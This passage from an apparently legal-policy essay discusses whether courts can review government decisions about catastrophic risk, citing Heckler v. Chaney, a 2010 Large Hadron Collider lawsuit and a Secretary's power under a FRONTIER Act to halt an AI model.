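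Johnson argues that the agencies are badly placed to judge the risk of such disasters, though he does not claim that the disasters are likely. The agencies want the experiment to go ahead, their scientists have careers invested in it, and people in general are poor at thinking about tiny probabilities. Politicians do little to correct this, because the danger sounds like science fiction. A judge has no stake in the result, so Johnson thinks generalist judges may have "surprising advantages", and he would let people sue without courts giving the agencies the usual deference. A judge can ask who paid for a safety report, or why an agency accepts a far higher risk from its own work than it would tolerate from a private company, without understanding particle physics.

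The law now offers almost no way to raise such questions. The government is immune from lawsuits unless it consents. The Federal Tort Claims Act allows only claims for damages after harm has occurred, and it excludes claims over officials' discretionary decisions. The Administrative Procedure Act mainly covers rules and orders and applies very little to an agency's own experiments. Congress passed both acts in 1946, before government science grew to its present scale.

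Vermeule and Johnson can both be right, because their arguments fit different decisions. A Secretary who halts a private company's model has no government project to protect, so deference on the science is reasonable as long as the judge checks for favouritism and revenge. If the armed forces depend on the model and the Secretary does not halt it, the government is close to judging its own risk, and Johnson's reasons for distrust apply.

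Judges are least likely to hear challenges to a regulator's refusal to act. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), death row prisoners asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using unapproved drugs in executions. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts generally cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce a law. The FRONTIER Act says only that the Secretary "may" issue an order, so the same rule would probably protect a refusal from review.

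Outsiders also struggle to show that a rare disaster threatens them in particular. In 2010 a federal appeals court dismissed a lawsuit over American support for the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The plaintiffs feared that the collider would destroy the Earth and wanted the government to prepare an environmental impact statement. The court found the fear speculative. It also found that, because the United States did not control the collider, the government's failure to prepare the statement would not be the cause of any such destruction.
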